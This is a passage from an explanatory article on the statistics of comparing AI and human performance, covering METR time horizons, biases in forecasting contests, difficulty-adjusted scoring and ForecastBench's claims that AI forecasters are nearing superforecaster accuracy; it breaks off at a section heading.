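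On this measure, the best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

These figures do not directly compare AI with people. The human times come only from successful attempts, so the measure doesn't account for how often people fail. If only 40% of skilled people could finish a type of one-hour task, an AI that finished half of those tasks would outperform them, but its horizon would be the same as if every skilled person could finish them. A horizon is also based on how long the tasks take humans, not how long the AI works. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks the agents complete.

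### How the choice of tasks affects the horizon

A horizon is independent of the mix of task lengths only if the logistic curve fits the agent's results well. *How to game the METR plot* describes a case where it did not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when METR introduced the measure in 2025, completed nearly 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours and none of those that take two to four. A single smooth curve had to fit both results, and it crossed 50% at 59 minutes, even though the model completed more than half of the one- to two-hour tasks.

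In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. He used an item response model, which estimates how hard each task was from which systems succeeded on it, and allowed the relationship between task length and difficulty to be curved. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take people two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Fithian's estimates predicted held-out results better than METR's original estimates did.

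Task length also leaves a lot of the variation in success unexplained. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If METR had included more tasks like the ones GPT-5 always completed, its horizon would have been longer, even with the same mix of lengths.

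The subject of the tasks matters even more. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In follow-up work, METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an AI has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a horizon of 27 hours always needs a description of the tasks it covers.

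### How few long tasks there are

A strong model succeeds on nearly all the shorter tasks, so the curve's position depends mostly on the longest ones. METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or longer, up from 14.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. Of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably.

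A rough calculation shows why the interval is so wide. A success rate near 50% on 19 tasks has a standard error of about 11 points. On the curve in the worked example, an agent that scores 61% instead of 50% at a given length has a horizon about 1.6 times as long. Chance alone can easily produce a difference of that size, which equals more than two months of progress if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

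METR responded by marking all measurements above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable, and its November report uses longer and harder tasks. Building such tasks is slow, and a commenter on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says that collecting an incomplete set of human times for two of METR's task collections took several researcher-years.

With so few long tasks, the statistical method also affects the result. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one mistake in the fitting procedure cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. Because the correction affects recent models most, it also changes the estimated speed of progress.

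Very long tasks may not be a natural category. METR does not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because separate people could do them at the same time. Cotra suspects that many large software projects are similar, since teams routinely divide them into pieces that take a few weeks. If so, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size, and a longer horizon would add little information about what it can do. Cotra thinks dividing projects this way probably won't work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well could itself take two months.

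### Whose times set the scale

Doubling every human time in METR's data would double every horizon, so the choice of human testers matters as much as the AI's results. METR's testers are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of them from leading universities, but they start each task with no knowledge of the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and says its times probably overstate how long an expert who already knew the code would take.

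Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect, because people who would have needed longer are more likely to give up. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, estimated that accounting for failures would lengthen the horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler also found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two testers would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

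Measured times matter most for the longest tasks, where they are also scarcest. In an online comment, Barry said that only about five of the 30 longest tasks have times from human testers. The lengths of the others are estimates.

Errors of this kind affect the trend less than the level. ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, because an error that stretches all the times equally doesn't affect growth rates. An error that grows with task length would affect them. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, for example, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for short tasks, and horizons would really be growing faster than the chart suggests. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

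### Clean tasks and ordinary work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are unrealistic. METR largely agrees, calling them much "cleaner" than real work because each is self-contained and a program can score the result, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check. The agents it tested did worse on the messier tasks in the original study, and agents' scores dropped substantially in later work when METR judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. METR defends the narrower claim that horizons on this kind of task have grown exponentially. An exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did.

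OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in ordinary work in October 2026, the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. These tasks are roughly similar in length but involve very different kinds of work. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs (watching for problems while a model learns) and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports the 25% success rate as a 75% failure rate.

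A team that gave its agents four monitoring tasks for every coding task would see a success rate of about 68%, while a team with the opposite mix would see 36%. The 46% figure wouldn't help either team much in estimating its own success rate.

The overall rate doubled in seven months, from 23% in March. Some of that rise could come from a change in the mix of tasks, because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents and may have learned which ones suit them. But if researchers came to trust the agents more and gave them harder work, that would have lowered the rate. Comparing March and October within each kind of task would remove most of this uncertainty.

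The success rate also depends on whether tasks completed with human help count. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports an earlier OpenAI finding that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Counting those assisted successes would more than double the score on tasks of that length, compared with counting only unassisted ones. OpenAI's 46% also has no human result to compare it with. People fail at some research tasks too, including a few that turn out to be impossible, so 100% is not the right comparison.

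Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the company figures to argue that METR's chart misleads people about real work. Naam compared 80% horizons that other analysts had extrapolated from METR's data with the same models' 80% horizons inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. For the best model available at the start of September, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies an internal figure of about 12 minutes.

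The direction of this gap is credible, since OpenAI itself says that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite. Its size is much less certain, because the larger number in each ratio is extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, not measured by METR. The size also depends heavily on the 80% threshold. If OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time at 12 minutes and 46% of the time at about three hours, their success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. On a logistic curve through those two points, the 75% horizon is about 20 minutes and the 50% horizon is more than two hours.

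### Forecasts that come due first

For a forecast, the relevant length is its horizon, meaning the time between the forecast and the answer. Testers can score a forecast only once the answer is known, so a forecasting contest's early results come entirely from its shortest questions.

Suppose an AI and a group of people answer 300 questions on 1 January. A hundred resolve after a week, a hundred after three months and a hundred after a year. The AI does better on the one-week questions, and the humans do better on the one-year questions.

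| | AI's Brier score | Humans' Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Due after a week | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Due after three months | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Due after a year | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Average at the end of January | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Average at the end of April | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Average after a year | 0.160 | 0.157 |

Lower scores are better, so the AI leads the published ranking for most of the year and then loses narrowly. If the humans had been better on the short questions, they would have led the early ranking.

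This problem never fully goes away in contests that keep adding questions. If the organisers ask ten one-month questions and ten twelve-month questions at the start of every month, then by the end of the fifteenth month 150 of the short questions have come due, but only 40 of the long ones. Long questions therefore make up only 21% of those scored, although they were half of those asked. After five years their share is still only 45%. Organisers can avoid the distortion by reporting each horizon separately, or by giving each horizon a fixed weight once enough of its questions have come due.

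### Early-resolution bias

Many questions ask whether something will happen by a deadline. These questions can resolve yes on any day before then, but they can resolve no only when the deadline passes. Anyone who scores the resolved questions before the deadline therefore has too many yeses in the set.

Suppose there are 100 questions of the form "Will X happen by the end of December?" and 30 of the events happen, spread evenly over the year. At the end of June, 15 questions have resolved to yes and none to no. The table shows how this affects a cautious forecaster, who knows the base rate and gives every event a probability of 30%, and an excitable one, who gives every event 90%.

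| | Resolved by the end of June | All questions, after December |
|---|---|---|
| Yes and no | 15 and 0 | 30 and 70 |
| Brier score of the cautious forecaster | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Brier score of the excitable forecaster | 0.01 | 0.57 |

In June the excitable forecaster has an almost perfect score, while the cautious one scores worse than someone who gives every event a 50% chance. By January their order has reversed. In a mid-year ranking, an AI that tends to overestimate the chance of dramatic events would therefore do very well against careful humans, and an overcautious AI would do badly.

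Changing the wording doesn't help. "Will the minister still be in office at the end of December?" can resolve early only to no. A contest that uses both wordings may have as many yeses as noes by mid-year, but something changed on every question resolved by then, so forecasters who expect too much change still have the advantage.

Leaving out the questions that resolved early is no better, since that would remove all 30 yeses. The simplest fix is to group questions by deadline and score them only after the deadline, even if some answers are known sooner. Organisers who can't wait can ask at the start for more than one probability, such as the chances that X happens by June and by December. At the end of June, they can then score the June forecasts for all 100 questions, with 15 yeses and 85 noes.

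The date of the forecast needs the same care. At the start of November, 25 of the 30 events have already happened, and 75 questions are still open. Five of those will resolve to yes, a base rate of 6.7%. An AI that enters then and forecasts 6.7% for every open question gets a Brier score of about 0.06, while humans who forecast the correct base rate in January get 0.21. Neither side knows anything beyond the base rate, so the whole gap comes from the ten months between their forecasts.

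### AI and human accuracy by forecast horizon

There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether AI compares better with humans on near-term or long-term questions. ForecastBench includes forecasts at horizons from a week to several years, but most published comparisons, including its headline ranking, combine them. METR's results do not answer this question, because they concern how long a task takes a person, not how far away a predicted event is.

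An AI can read the day's news on thousands of topics and revise its forecasts every morning, which should help most when the answer is days away. People who know a subject well may have a better sense of how slowly institutions act, which should help more over years. But as the horizon grows, both have less information to go on beyond the base rate, b. If both end up forecasting b, each has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b) and the gap between them disappears. A tie on distant questions could therefore mean that the two are equally skilled, or that skill makes no difference on those questions.

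Small gaps are also hard to detect. If the difference between the AI's and the humans' scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2, it takes about 180 independent questions for a true gap of 0.03 to be twice its standard error. A gap of 0.01 takes 1,600. Contests collect that many short-term questions quickly, but long-term ones accumulate slowly. A comparison of ten-year forecasts made in 2024 will not be complete until 2034, when the AI models that made them will be long out of date.

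## Adjusting scores for difficulty

ForecastBench compares current AI systems with superforecasters who answered its questions in July 2024. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger note in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, answered none of the same questions. A lower Brier score could therefore mean more skill or easier questions. *An IRT forecasting model* points out that the same is true when forecasters choose their own questions.

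A difficulty adjustment estimates how hard each question was and corrects the scores for it. The standard method is the two-way model, which treats each score as a sum:

score = participant effect + item effect + error

With Brier scores, a lower participant effect means a better forecaster, and a higher item effect means a harder question. In this hypothetical table of four questions, a new AI and a human panel never answer the same one, but an old AI answers all of them.

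| Question | New AI | Human panel | Old AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.14 | | 0.20 |
| 3 | | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 4 | | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Raw average | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Setting the old AI's effect to zero makes its scores the item effects. The new AI scores 0.06 below the old one on both of its questions, so its effect is −0.06. The humans score 0.08 below the old AI on both of theirs, so their effect is −0.08. Adding the average item effect, 0.23, to each side's effect gives its expected average score across all four questions, which is 0.17 for the new AI and 0.15 for the humans. The adjustment shrinks the new AI's lead from 0.08 to 0.02 because the humans' questions were harder.

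Setting the old AI to zero is a convention, since any other starting point would give the same differences between participants. Real scores include chance variation, so no set of effects fits every cell exactly. A computer instead finds the effects with the smallest total squared error.

### Chains of shared questions

Without the old AI, the table would have no unique solution. The model would fit equally well if questions 1 and 2 were 0.1 harder and the new AI were 0.1 better. Economists have the same problem when they use the two-way model to separate the effects of teachers and students on test scores. *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data* (Jochmans and Weidner, 2016) treats such data as a network and shows that the model can compare only participants connected by a chain of shared items.

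A chain can have many links. A new AI may share questions with last year's model, which shares others with an older model, which answered the same questions as the humans. Suppose the gap between two participants' scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2, and neighbours in the chain share 100 questions. The estimated gap across each link then has a standard error of 0.2/√100 = 0.02. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so a chain of k links has a standard error of 0.02√k.

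| Links in the chain | Standard error | Gap equal to two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same questions) | 0.020 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.028 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 0.060 | 0.12 |

A single weak link can make the whole estimate unreliable. If one pair of neighbours shares only four questions, that link alone has a standard error of 0.1. Parallel chains help because their errors partly cancel. ForecastBench has many parallel chains because it gives each round of questions to many AI models, but the chains help less if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

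Jochmans and Weidner found a weakly connected network in data on elementary school teachers in North Carolina. The usual formulas gave standard errors about 40% too small, and the estimated teacher effects varied more than the true ones. In a leaderboard, the same bias would exaggerate the differences between participants.

Each linking participant must also be equally skilled on both sets of questions. An AI model trained in 2024 has increasingly outdated information, so its forecasts for 2026 may be worse for that reason alone. In the two-way model, this decline would look like harder questions, and newer AI systems that answered them would get too much credit. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026, pseudonymous) says that ForecastBench stops using an AI model to estimate difficulty once it is more than a year past its training cutoff.

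That reduces the problem but doesn't replace the missing human answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, warns that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time. New human forecasts on current questions would make the chain unnecessary.

### Market prices, peer scores and skill scores

ForecastBench uses the two-way model for questions generated from datasets, such as economic statistics. For questions taken from prediction markets, its main leaderboard uses the market's Brier score as the measure of difficulty and subtracts it from each participant's score.

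Suppose a market gives an event a 90% chance and it happens. The market scores 0.01. An AI that forecast 80% scores 0.04, and subtracting the market's score gives an adjusted score of +0.03. On another question, the market gives a 40% chance to an event that happens and scores 0.36. Humans who forecast 50% score 0.25, or −0.11 after adjustment. Lower scores are better, so the AI has the better raw score, but only the humans beat the market.

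Because the market has a price for every question, it provides a direct basis for comparing all the participants, however few questions they share. A question's difficulty also stays fixed once the answer is known. Dominus checked 2,987 market questions over five days in August 2026, and none of the market-based difficulties changed. On a separate ForecastBench leaderboard that applies the two-way model to the same questions, all 2,987 difficulty estimates changed, since each new result can alter every estimate. However, the market-based method only works where a market exists, and a market with few traders may be a poor guide to difficulty.

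Subtracting the market's score cannot change the ranking of participants who answered the same questions, because everyone's average changes by the same amount. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) proves this and confirms it on 25 rounds of ForecastBench data.

Forecasting platforms can also measure participants against each other. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the peer score as the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If three people give 80%, 60% and 40% to an event that happens, their log scores are −0.22, −0.51 and −0.92, and their peer scores are +49, +6 and −55. The peer scores on any question add up to zero, so a hard question doesn't lower everyone's score.

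But a peer score depends on who else took part. Suppose all the events in two contests happen, and the questions are equally hard. Humans who say 70% in a contest where the others say 60% get +15. An AI that says 80% in a contest where the others say 85% gets −6, although its forecasts were better than the humans'. Peer scores alone can't correct for the strength of the competition, but the two-way model can if some participants enter both contests.

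Skill scores compare forecasters with a reference forecast by taking a ratio, which can be unstable. If a market gives 98% to an event that happens, its Brier score is 0.0004, and a forecaster who says 95% scores 0.0025. The gap is trivial, but the forecaster's skill score on that question is 1 − 0.0025/0.0004, or −525%. Averaging Brier scores over many questions before dividing makes such extremes much less likely. Vaticinus Research prefers differences to ratios because ratios are biased and unstable in small samples.

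The Forecasting Research Institute tested its method on simulated forecasters whose true skill was known. Dominus reports the rank correlations between each measure and the truth, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking:

| Measure | Rank correlation with true skill |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Absolute Brier skill score | 0.78 |
| Raw Brier score | 0.64 |

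If the scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.91 puts about 87% of pairs of forecasters in the right order, compared with 73% for a correlation of 0.64. The adjustment is a large improvement, but it still gets about one pair in eight wrong. The simulation included scenarios in which the market's difficulty matched the forecasters' difficulty unusually poorly. Comparing AI with humans is further complicated because the same question may be hard for one and easy for the other.

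### Questions that are hard for only one side

The two-way model gives each question a single difficulty, so it assumes that a harder question raises everyone's Brier score by the same amount. In this hypothetical example, AI systems are better at questions about data, while people are better at questions that require judgement.

| Average Brier score | Data questions | Judgement questions |
|---|---|---|
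| New AI | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Human experts | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Old AI | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Human amateurs | 0.25 | 0.15 |

On an even mix of questions, the new AI and the experts would tie at 0.15. Suppose, though, that the new AI answers only data questions and the experts answer only judgement questions. The adjusted result then depends on who provides the link:

- If the old AI answers both kinds of question, the new AI beats it by 0.05 and the experts beat it by 0.15. The experts win by 0.10.
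- If the amateurs answer both kinds, the new AI beats them by 0.15 and the experts beat them by 0.05. The new AI wins by 0.10.

Both results are calculated correctly. The old and new AIs both find judgement questions 0.10 harder than data questions, so using the old AI as the link correctly predicts how the new AI would do on the experts' questions. Using the amateurs as the link correctly predicts how the experts would do on the AI's questions. Each result is true for one kind of question but wrong about forecasting in general. More data would not remove this error, because it comes from the model's assumption rather than chance.

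On ForecastBench's dataset questions, AI models link the 2024 superforecasters to current systems. The adjusted gap is therefore best read as an estimate of how current AI would have done on the superforecasters' questions. It is less informative about how the superforecasters would do on today's questions. Even the first estimate holds only if AI has improved by about the same amount on every kind of question since 2024.

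### How market difficulty affects other forecasters

Dominus tested a similar assumption for market questions. Subtracting the market's full Brier score makes sense if a question that is one unit harder for the market is also one unit harder for other forecasters. Across 423,396 resolved forecasts, the slope was

covariance / variance = 0.0147 / 0.0218 ≈ 0.67

On a question where the market's Brier score is 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's is only about 0.067 higher. ForecastBench still subtracts the full 0.10, so the forecaster's adjusted score improves by about 0.033. That is nearly twice the superforecasters' lead over the market, which was 0.0173 on the 57 resolved market questions from their round. A participant with harder questions could therefore gain an advantage from the adjustment alone.

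Caution alone can produce a slope below 1, so such a slope doesn't prove that forecasters have special insight into hard questions. Suppose the market's probability is always 90% and a forecaster with no extra information always gives 80%. When the event happens, the market scores 0.01 and the forecaster scores 0.04. When it doesn't, they score 0.81 and 0.64. The market's score rises by 0.80 between the two outcomes and the forecaster's by 0.60, so the slope is 0.75.

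Dominus also grouped the questions by how close the market price was to 50%, a measure that doesn't depend on the outcome. The average forecaster did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%. The difference between the extreme groups was 0.035 for all forecasters, but only 0.013 for the 90 that beat the market or were statistically level with it.

The bias has almost no effect on the superforecasters' result. Compared with the full set, their questions more often had middling prices and less often had prices near 0% or 100%, and the effects of these differences nearly cancel. Correcting for the mix using the pattern of the 90 stronger forecasters changes the superforecasters' adjusted score from −0.0173 to −0.0179, slightly in their favour.

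This is good evidence that the mix of market prices did not cause the market-based adjustment to create or hide a large superforecaster lead. It is weaker evidence that questions are equally hard for AI and humans, because almost all the forecasters in the data are AI systems, and Dominus had to assume that superforecasters follow the same pattern as the stronger entries. Questions with the same market price can also differ in subject or in how much judgement they need, and grouping by price would miss those differences.

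### Item response theory

The two-way model works less well for tests with right and wrong answers. If a participant is 20 points better than average and the average score on a question is 90%, the model predicts a score of 110%. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, avoids this by using a curve that stays between 0% and 100%. In its common two-parameter form, the chance of a correct answer is

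P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Discrimination determines how sharply the item separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones:

| Ability minus difficulty | Correct if a = 1 | Correct if a = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 5% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |

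A test can estimate people's abilities even if they answer different questions, as long as shared questions or shared test-takers connect the results. A statistical model with more parameters can also allow for guessing, for example by giving even the weakest test-taker a 20% chance of answering a five-option question correctly.

Brazil uses such a three-parameter model to score its national school-leaving exam, the ENEM. Taschetto and Fileto's *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory* applies the official difficulty estimates to language models' answers. This puts AI on a scale built for people, which most AI benchmarks can't do. But the scale assumes test-takers who get hard questions right will usually get easy ones right too. If an AI solves questions most students miss and fails ones most students solve, its ability score describes its results poorly,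 even if a real student has exactly the same score.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI uses the same kind of curve to compare AI models that took different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind Epoch's Capabilities Index. The researchers treat each benchmark as one large item with its own difficulty and slope, and each model as having a single capability, then choose the values that best predict the published scores.

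Their data had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs were missing. To keep the network connected, they left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They also fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, at 0 and its slope at 1. GPT-4 received 1.60 and GPT-5 received 2.65, for which the curve predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

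The method lets researchers compare models from different years even after the older benchmarks have become too easy to separate new models. But Ho and colleagues think it overestimates the difficulty of new, very hard benchmarks, because few models have yet scored well on them. The method also assumes that each model has a single overall capability, which is only approximately true. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

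Such gaps are probably wider between AI and people. In late 2025, a commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* noted that the index had no human baseline. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds several levels of human performance to a similar index. But it calls putting AI and humans on one axis "arguably quite objectionable", because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so it extends the model to four abilities.

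Adjusting for difficulty on a single capability axis cannot make a comparison independent of the question mix when AI and humans have different strengths. Suppose an AI scores 50% on both a visual puzzle benchmark and a mathematics benchmark, while people score 95% on the puzzles and 5% on the mathematics. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1 and the AI's capability is 0, both have a difficulty of 0. The best-fitting human capability is also 0, so AI and humans tie on the index. If the designers add a second puzzle benchmark with the same results, the best fit predicts a human score of 65% on all three benchmarks. This raises human capability to 0.62 and puts people ahead, although nobody's performance has changed.

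Some researchers use human work as a reference point instead of placing people on the scale. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, adapts Epoch AI's method to measure how far AI agents beat or fall short of human reference solutions. The human reference gets no score on the index because it is the baseline for the agents' scores. The index can show which agents are better at surpassing those solutions, but not how much human programmers vary or where another expert would rank.

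*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimates difficulty from AI models' answers and then converts it into the time a person would need. Ho and colleagues likewise found that their capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale. Human hours are easier to understand than a score but, like METR's horizons, they leave out how often people fail.

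### Tests that measure more than one ability

In September 2026, the research institute Ai2 introduced a method that estimates several abilities from individual questions. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) covers 100 language models, 16 benchmarks and more than 34,000 questions. In a typical model with two abilities, the single term a(θ − b) becomes

a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b

so a question can depend on one ability, the other or both. Ai2 did not tell the program what each benchmark was supposed to measure. It found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety.

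Some benchmarks had misleading labels. BBQ, which researchers usually count as a safety benchmark, tests whether models rely on social stereotypes. Its scores correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning but only −0.06 with the safety dimension. A model with a low BBQ score may therefore have misunderstood the questions rather than relied on stereotypes. An average of safety benchmarks that includes BBQ would rise with better reasoning as well as with safer behaviour.

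BenchMIRT predicted whether a model would answer an unseen question correctly with 79% accuracy, compared with 70% for a method that used only the model's average on the benchmark. But the plain average was slightly better for ranking models on randomly chosen new questions. BenchMIRT is useful mainly for finding out what the questions measure.

All 100 test-takers were language models released by March 2025, so the results are not direct evidence about people. Adding human answers could reveal other dimensions. For example, if every model fails a certain kind of visual puzzle, their scores on it don't vary and can't be used to estimate that ability, even if most people solve the puzzles easily.

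Another approach is to rate what each question requires before using anyone's answers. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Lexin Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with written rubrics for 18 demands, such as reasoning and specialised knowledge. A language model applies the rubrics to each question, and the researchers estimate the level of each demand that an AI system can handle. Because the ratings don't come from test results, a question isn't rated easy just because one group did well on it. With human answers to the same questions, researchers could compare people and AI at each level of demand. But the ratings can miss what makes a question hard only for people or only for AI. For example, counting the letters in a word requires little knowledge or reasoning by human standards, but language models have often got it wrong because they process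 text in chunks instead of letters.

Psychologists can test directly for items that favour one group, using a method called differential item functioning. It checks whether people from two groups who have the same overall ability do equally well on each item. If 90% of AI systems and 50% of humans of the same overall ability solve a problem, the problem has no single difficulty that applies to both groups.

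*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applied tests of this kind to OpenAI and Anthropic models on a safety benchmark. It had only 21 models from one company and 11 from the other, so it used simpler methods instead of estimating separate item difficulties for each group. Comparing AI with humans would also require many test-takers on both sides, and AI models from the same company are too similar to count as fully independent. These tests also usually estimate overall ability from the same items they are checking. They can find questions that favour AI more than the other questions do, but if every question favours AI by the same amount, they will count the whole advantage as greater ability.

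## The claim that AI forecasters match superforecasters

In September 2024, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, said they had built a "superhuman" AI forecaster. They tested it on 177 past questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The AI's Brier score was 0.0934, against 0.0952 for the site's crowd of human forecasters (lower is better). Added up over all 177 questions, that lead is 0.32. A forecaster would gain more than that on a single question by giving 90% instead of 40% to an event that happened.

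The lead also depended on how the researchers processed the forecasts. The AI's original score was 0.0999, worse than the crowd's. The AI moved ahead only after they rescaled its probabilities to correct for over- or underconfidence, and they did not rescale the crowd's. Because the events had already happened, some of the articles the system found online may have revealed the outcomes. The same month, the AI researcher Danny Halawi reported that the result did not hold on a different set of questions.

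### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench avoids leaked answers by asking only about the future. Every two weeks it gives AI systems 500 new yes-or-no questions, which Bastani and colleagues divide into two kinds:

- A program builds 250 dataset questions from templates and regularly updated data, such as economic statistics, share prices and counts of violent events. One, from September 2025, asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than its 30-day average over roughly the past year.
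- The other 250 are market questions, which come from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and RAND. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

The human forecasts in the comparison all come from 21 July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered a set of questions that included 90 market questions. By August 2026, 57 of the market questions had resolved, according to Dominus, and the superforecasters also had 521 scored answers to dataset questions. One dataset question can count up to eight times, with a different date each time. ForecastBench averages the scores for the two types separately and weights the averages equally.

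| | Market | Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' scored answers | 57 | 521 |
| Weight in the overall score | 50% | 50% |
| Weight if every answer counted equally | 10% | 90% |
| Actual weight of one answer | 0.88% | 0.10% |

Under ForecastBench's rule, one market answer counts as much as nine dataset answers. Suppose an AI leads humans by 1 point on dataset questions and trails them by 4 on market questions. The humans would win by 1.5 points under this rule, but the AI would win by 0.5 if every answer counted equally.

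The equal weights make sense because dataset questions would otherwise make up nearly all of the score, and they mostly reward looking up figures and working out base rates, which computers do well. But equal weights also make the score less precise. If answers of both types were independent and equally noisy, the 57 market answers would cause 90% of the chance variation in the superforecasters' overall score. The other 33 market questions were still open after two years, so the score may also suffer from early-resolution bias.

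ForecastBench publishes several leaderboards. The baseline board is for AI models without tools or market prices. The tournament board allows any tools and supplies the market price with each market question. New entries join the tournament board after 50 days, but appear after about ten days on a preliminary board that scores only dataset questions. Using the preliminary board to judge overall forecasting ability therefore gives market questions no weight.

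Some news coverage in spring 2026 claimed that AI forecasters match superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March, but three had dropped below them by mid-April as more questions resolved. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

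### The Brier Index

Since March 2026, the leaderboards have shown a new measure, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Perfect forecasts score 100 on the index. Saying 50% every time scores 50, because it gives a Brier score of 0.25, whose square root is 0.5. When the measure was introduced, superforecasters had an overall Brier score of 0.086 and an index of 70.6, while the best AI systems had 0.103 and 67.9. The index is not the percentage of questions a forecaster got right. Someone who gives 51% to every event that happens and 49% to every event that doesn't is on the correct side every time but scores 51.

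Because the index uses a square root, the same improvement in Brier score adds more points when the score is already good. Lowering the score from 0.26 to 0.25 adds 1 point to the index, but lowering it from 0.05 to 0.04 adds 2.4. A trend that is straight on one scale is therefore curved on the other. By extending the trend in AI scores, Kučinskas and colleagues projected that AI would catch up with superforecasters in March 2027 on the Brier scale and in May 2027 on the index.

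They also point out that the new measure leaves the rankings unchanged, since a lower Brier score always gives a higher index. That is true for one set of questions. It can fail for an overall score if the index is calculated for each question type before averaging, as in this hypothetical example:

| | Dataset questions | Market questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's Brier score | 0.160 | 0.090 | 0.125 |
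| Humans' Brier score | 0.210 | 0.044 | 0.127 |
| AI's Brier Index | 60.0 | 70.0 | 65.0 |
| Humans' Brier Index | 54.2 | 79.0 | 66.6 |

The AI wins on the average Brier score, and the humans win on the average index.

The index can also reward exaggeration when there are few questions. On a single question, someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect an index of 58 if they forecast 70%, but 70 if they forecast 100%. This incentive nearly disappears over hundreds of questions.

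### From a human lead to "likely parity"

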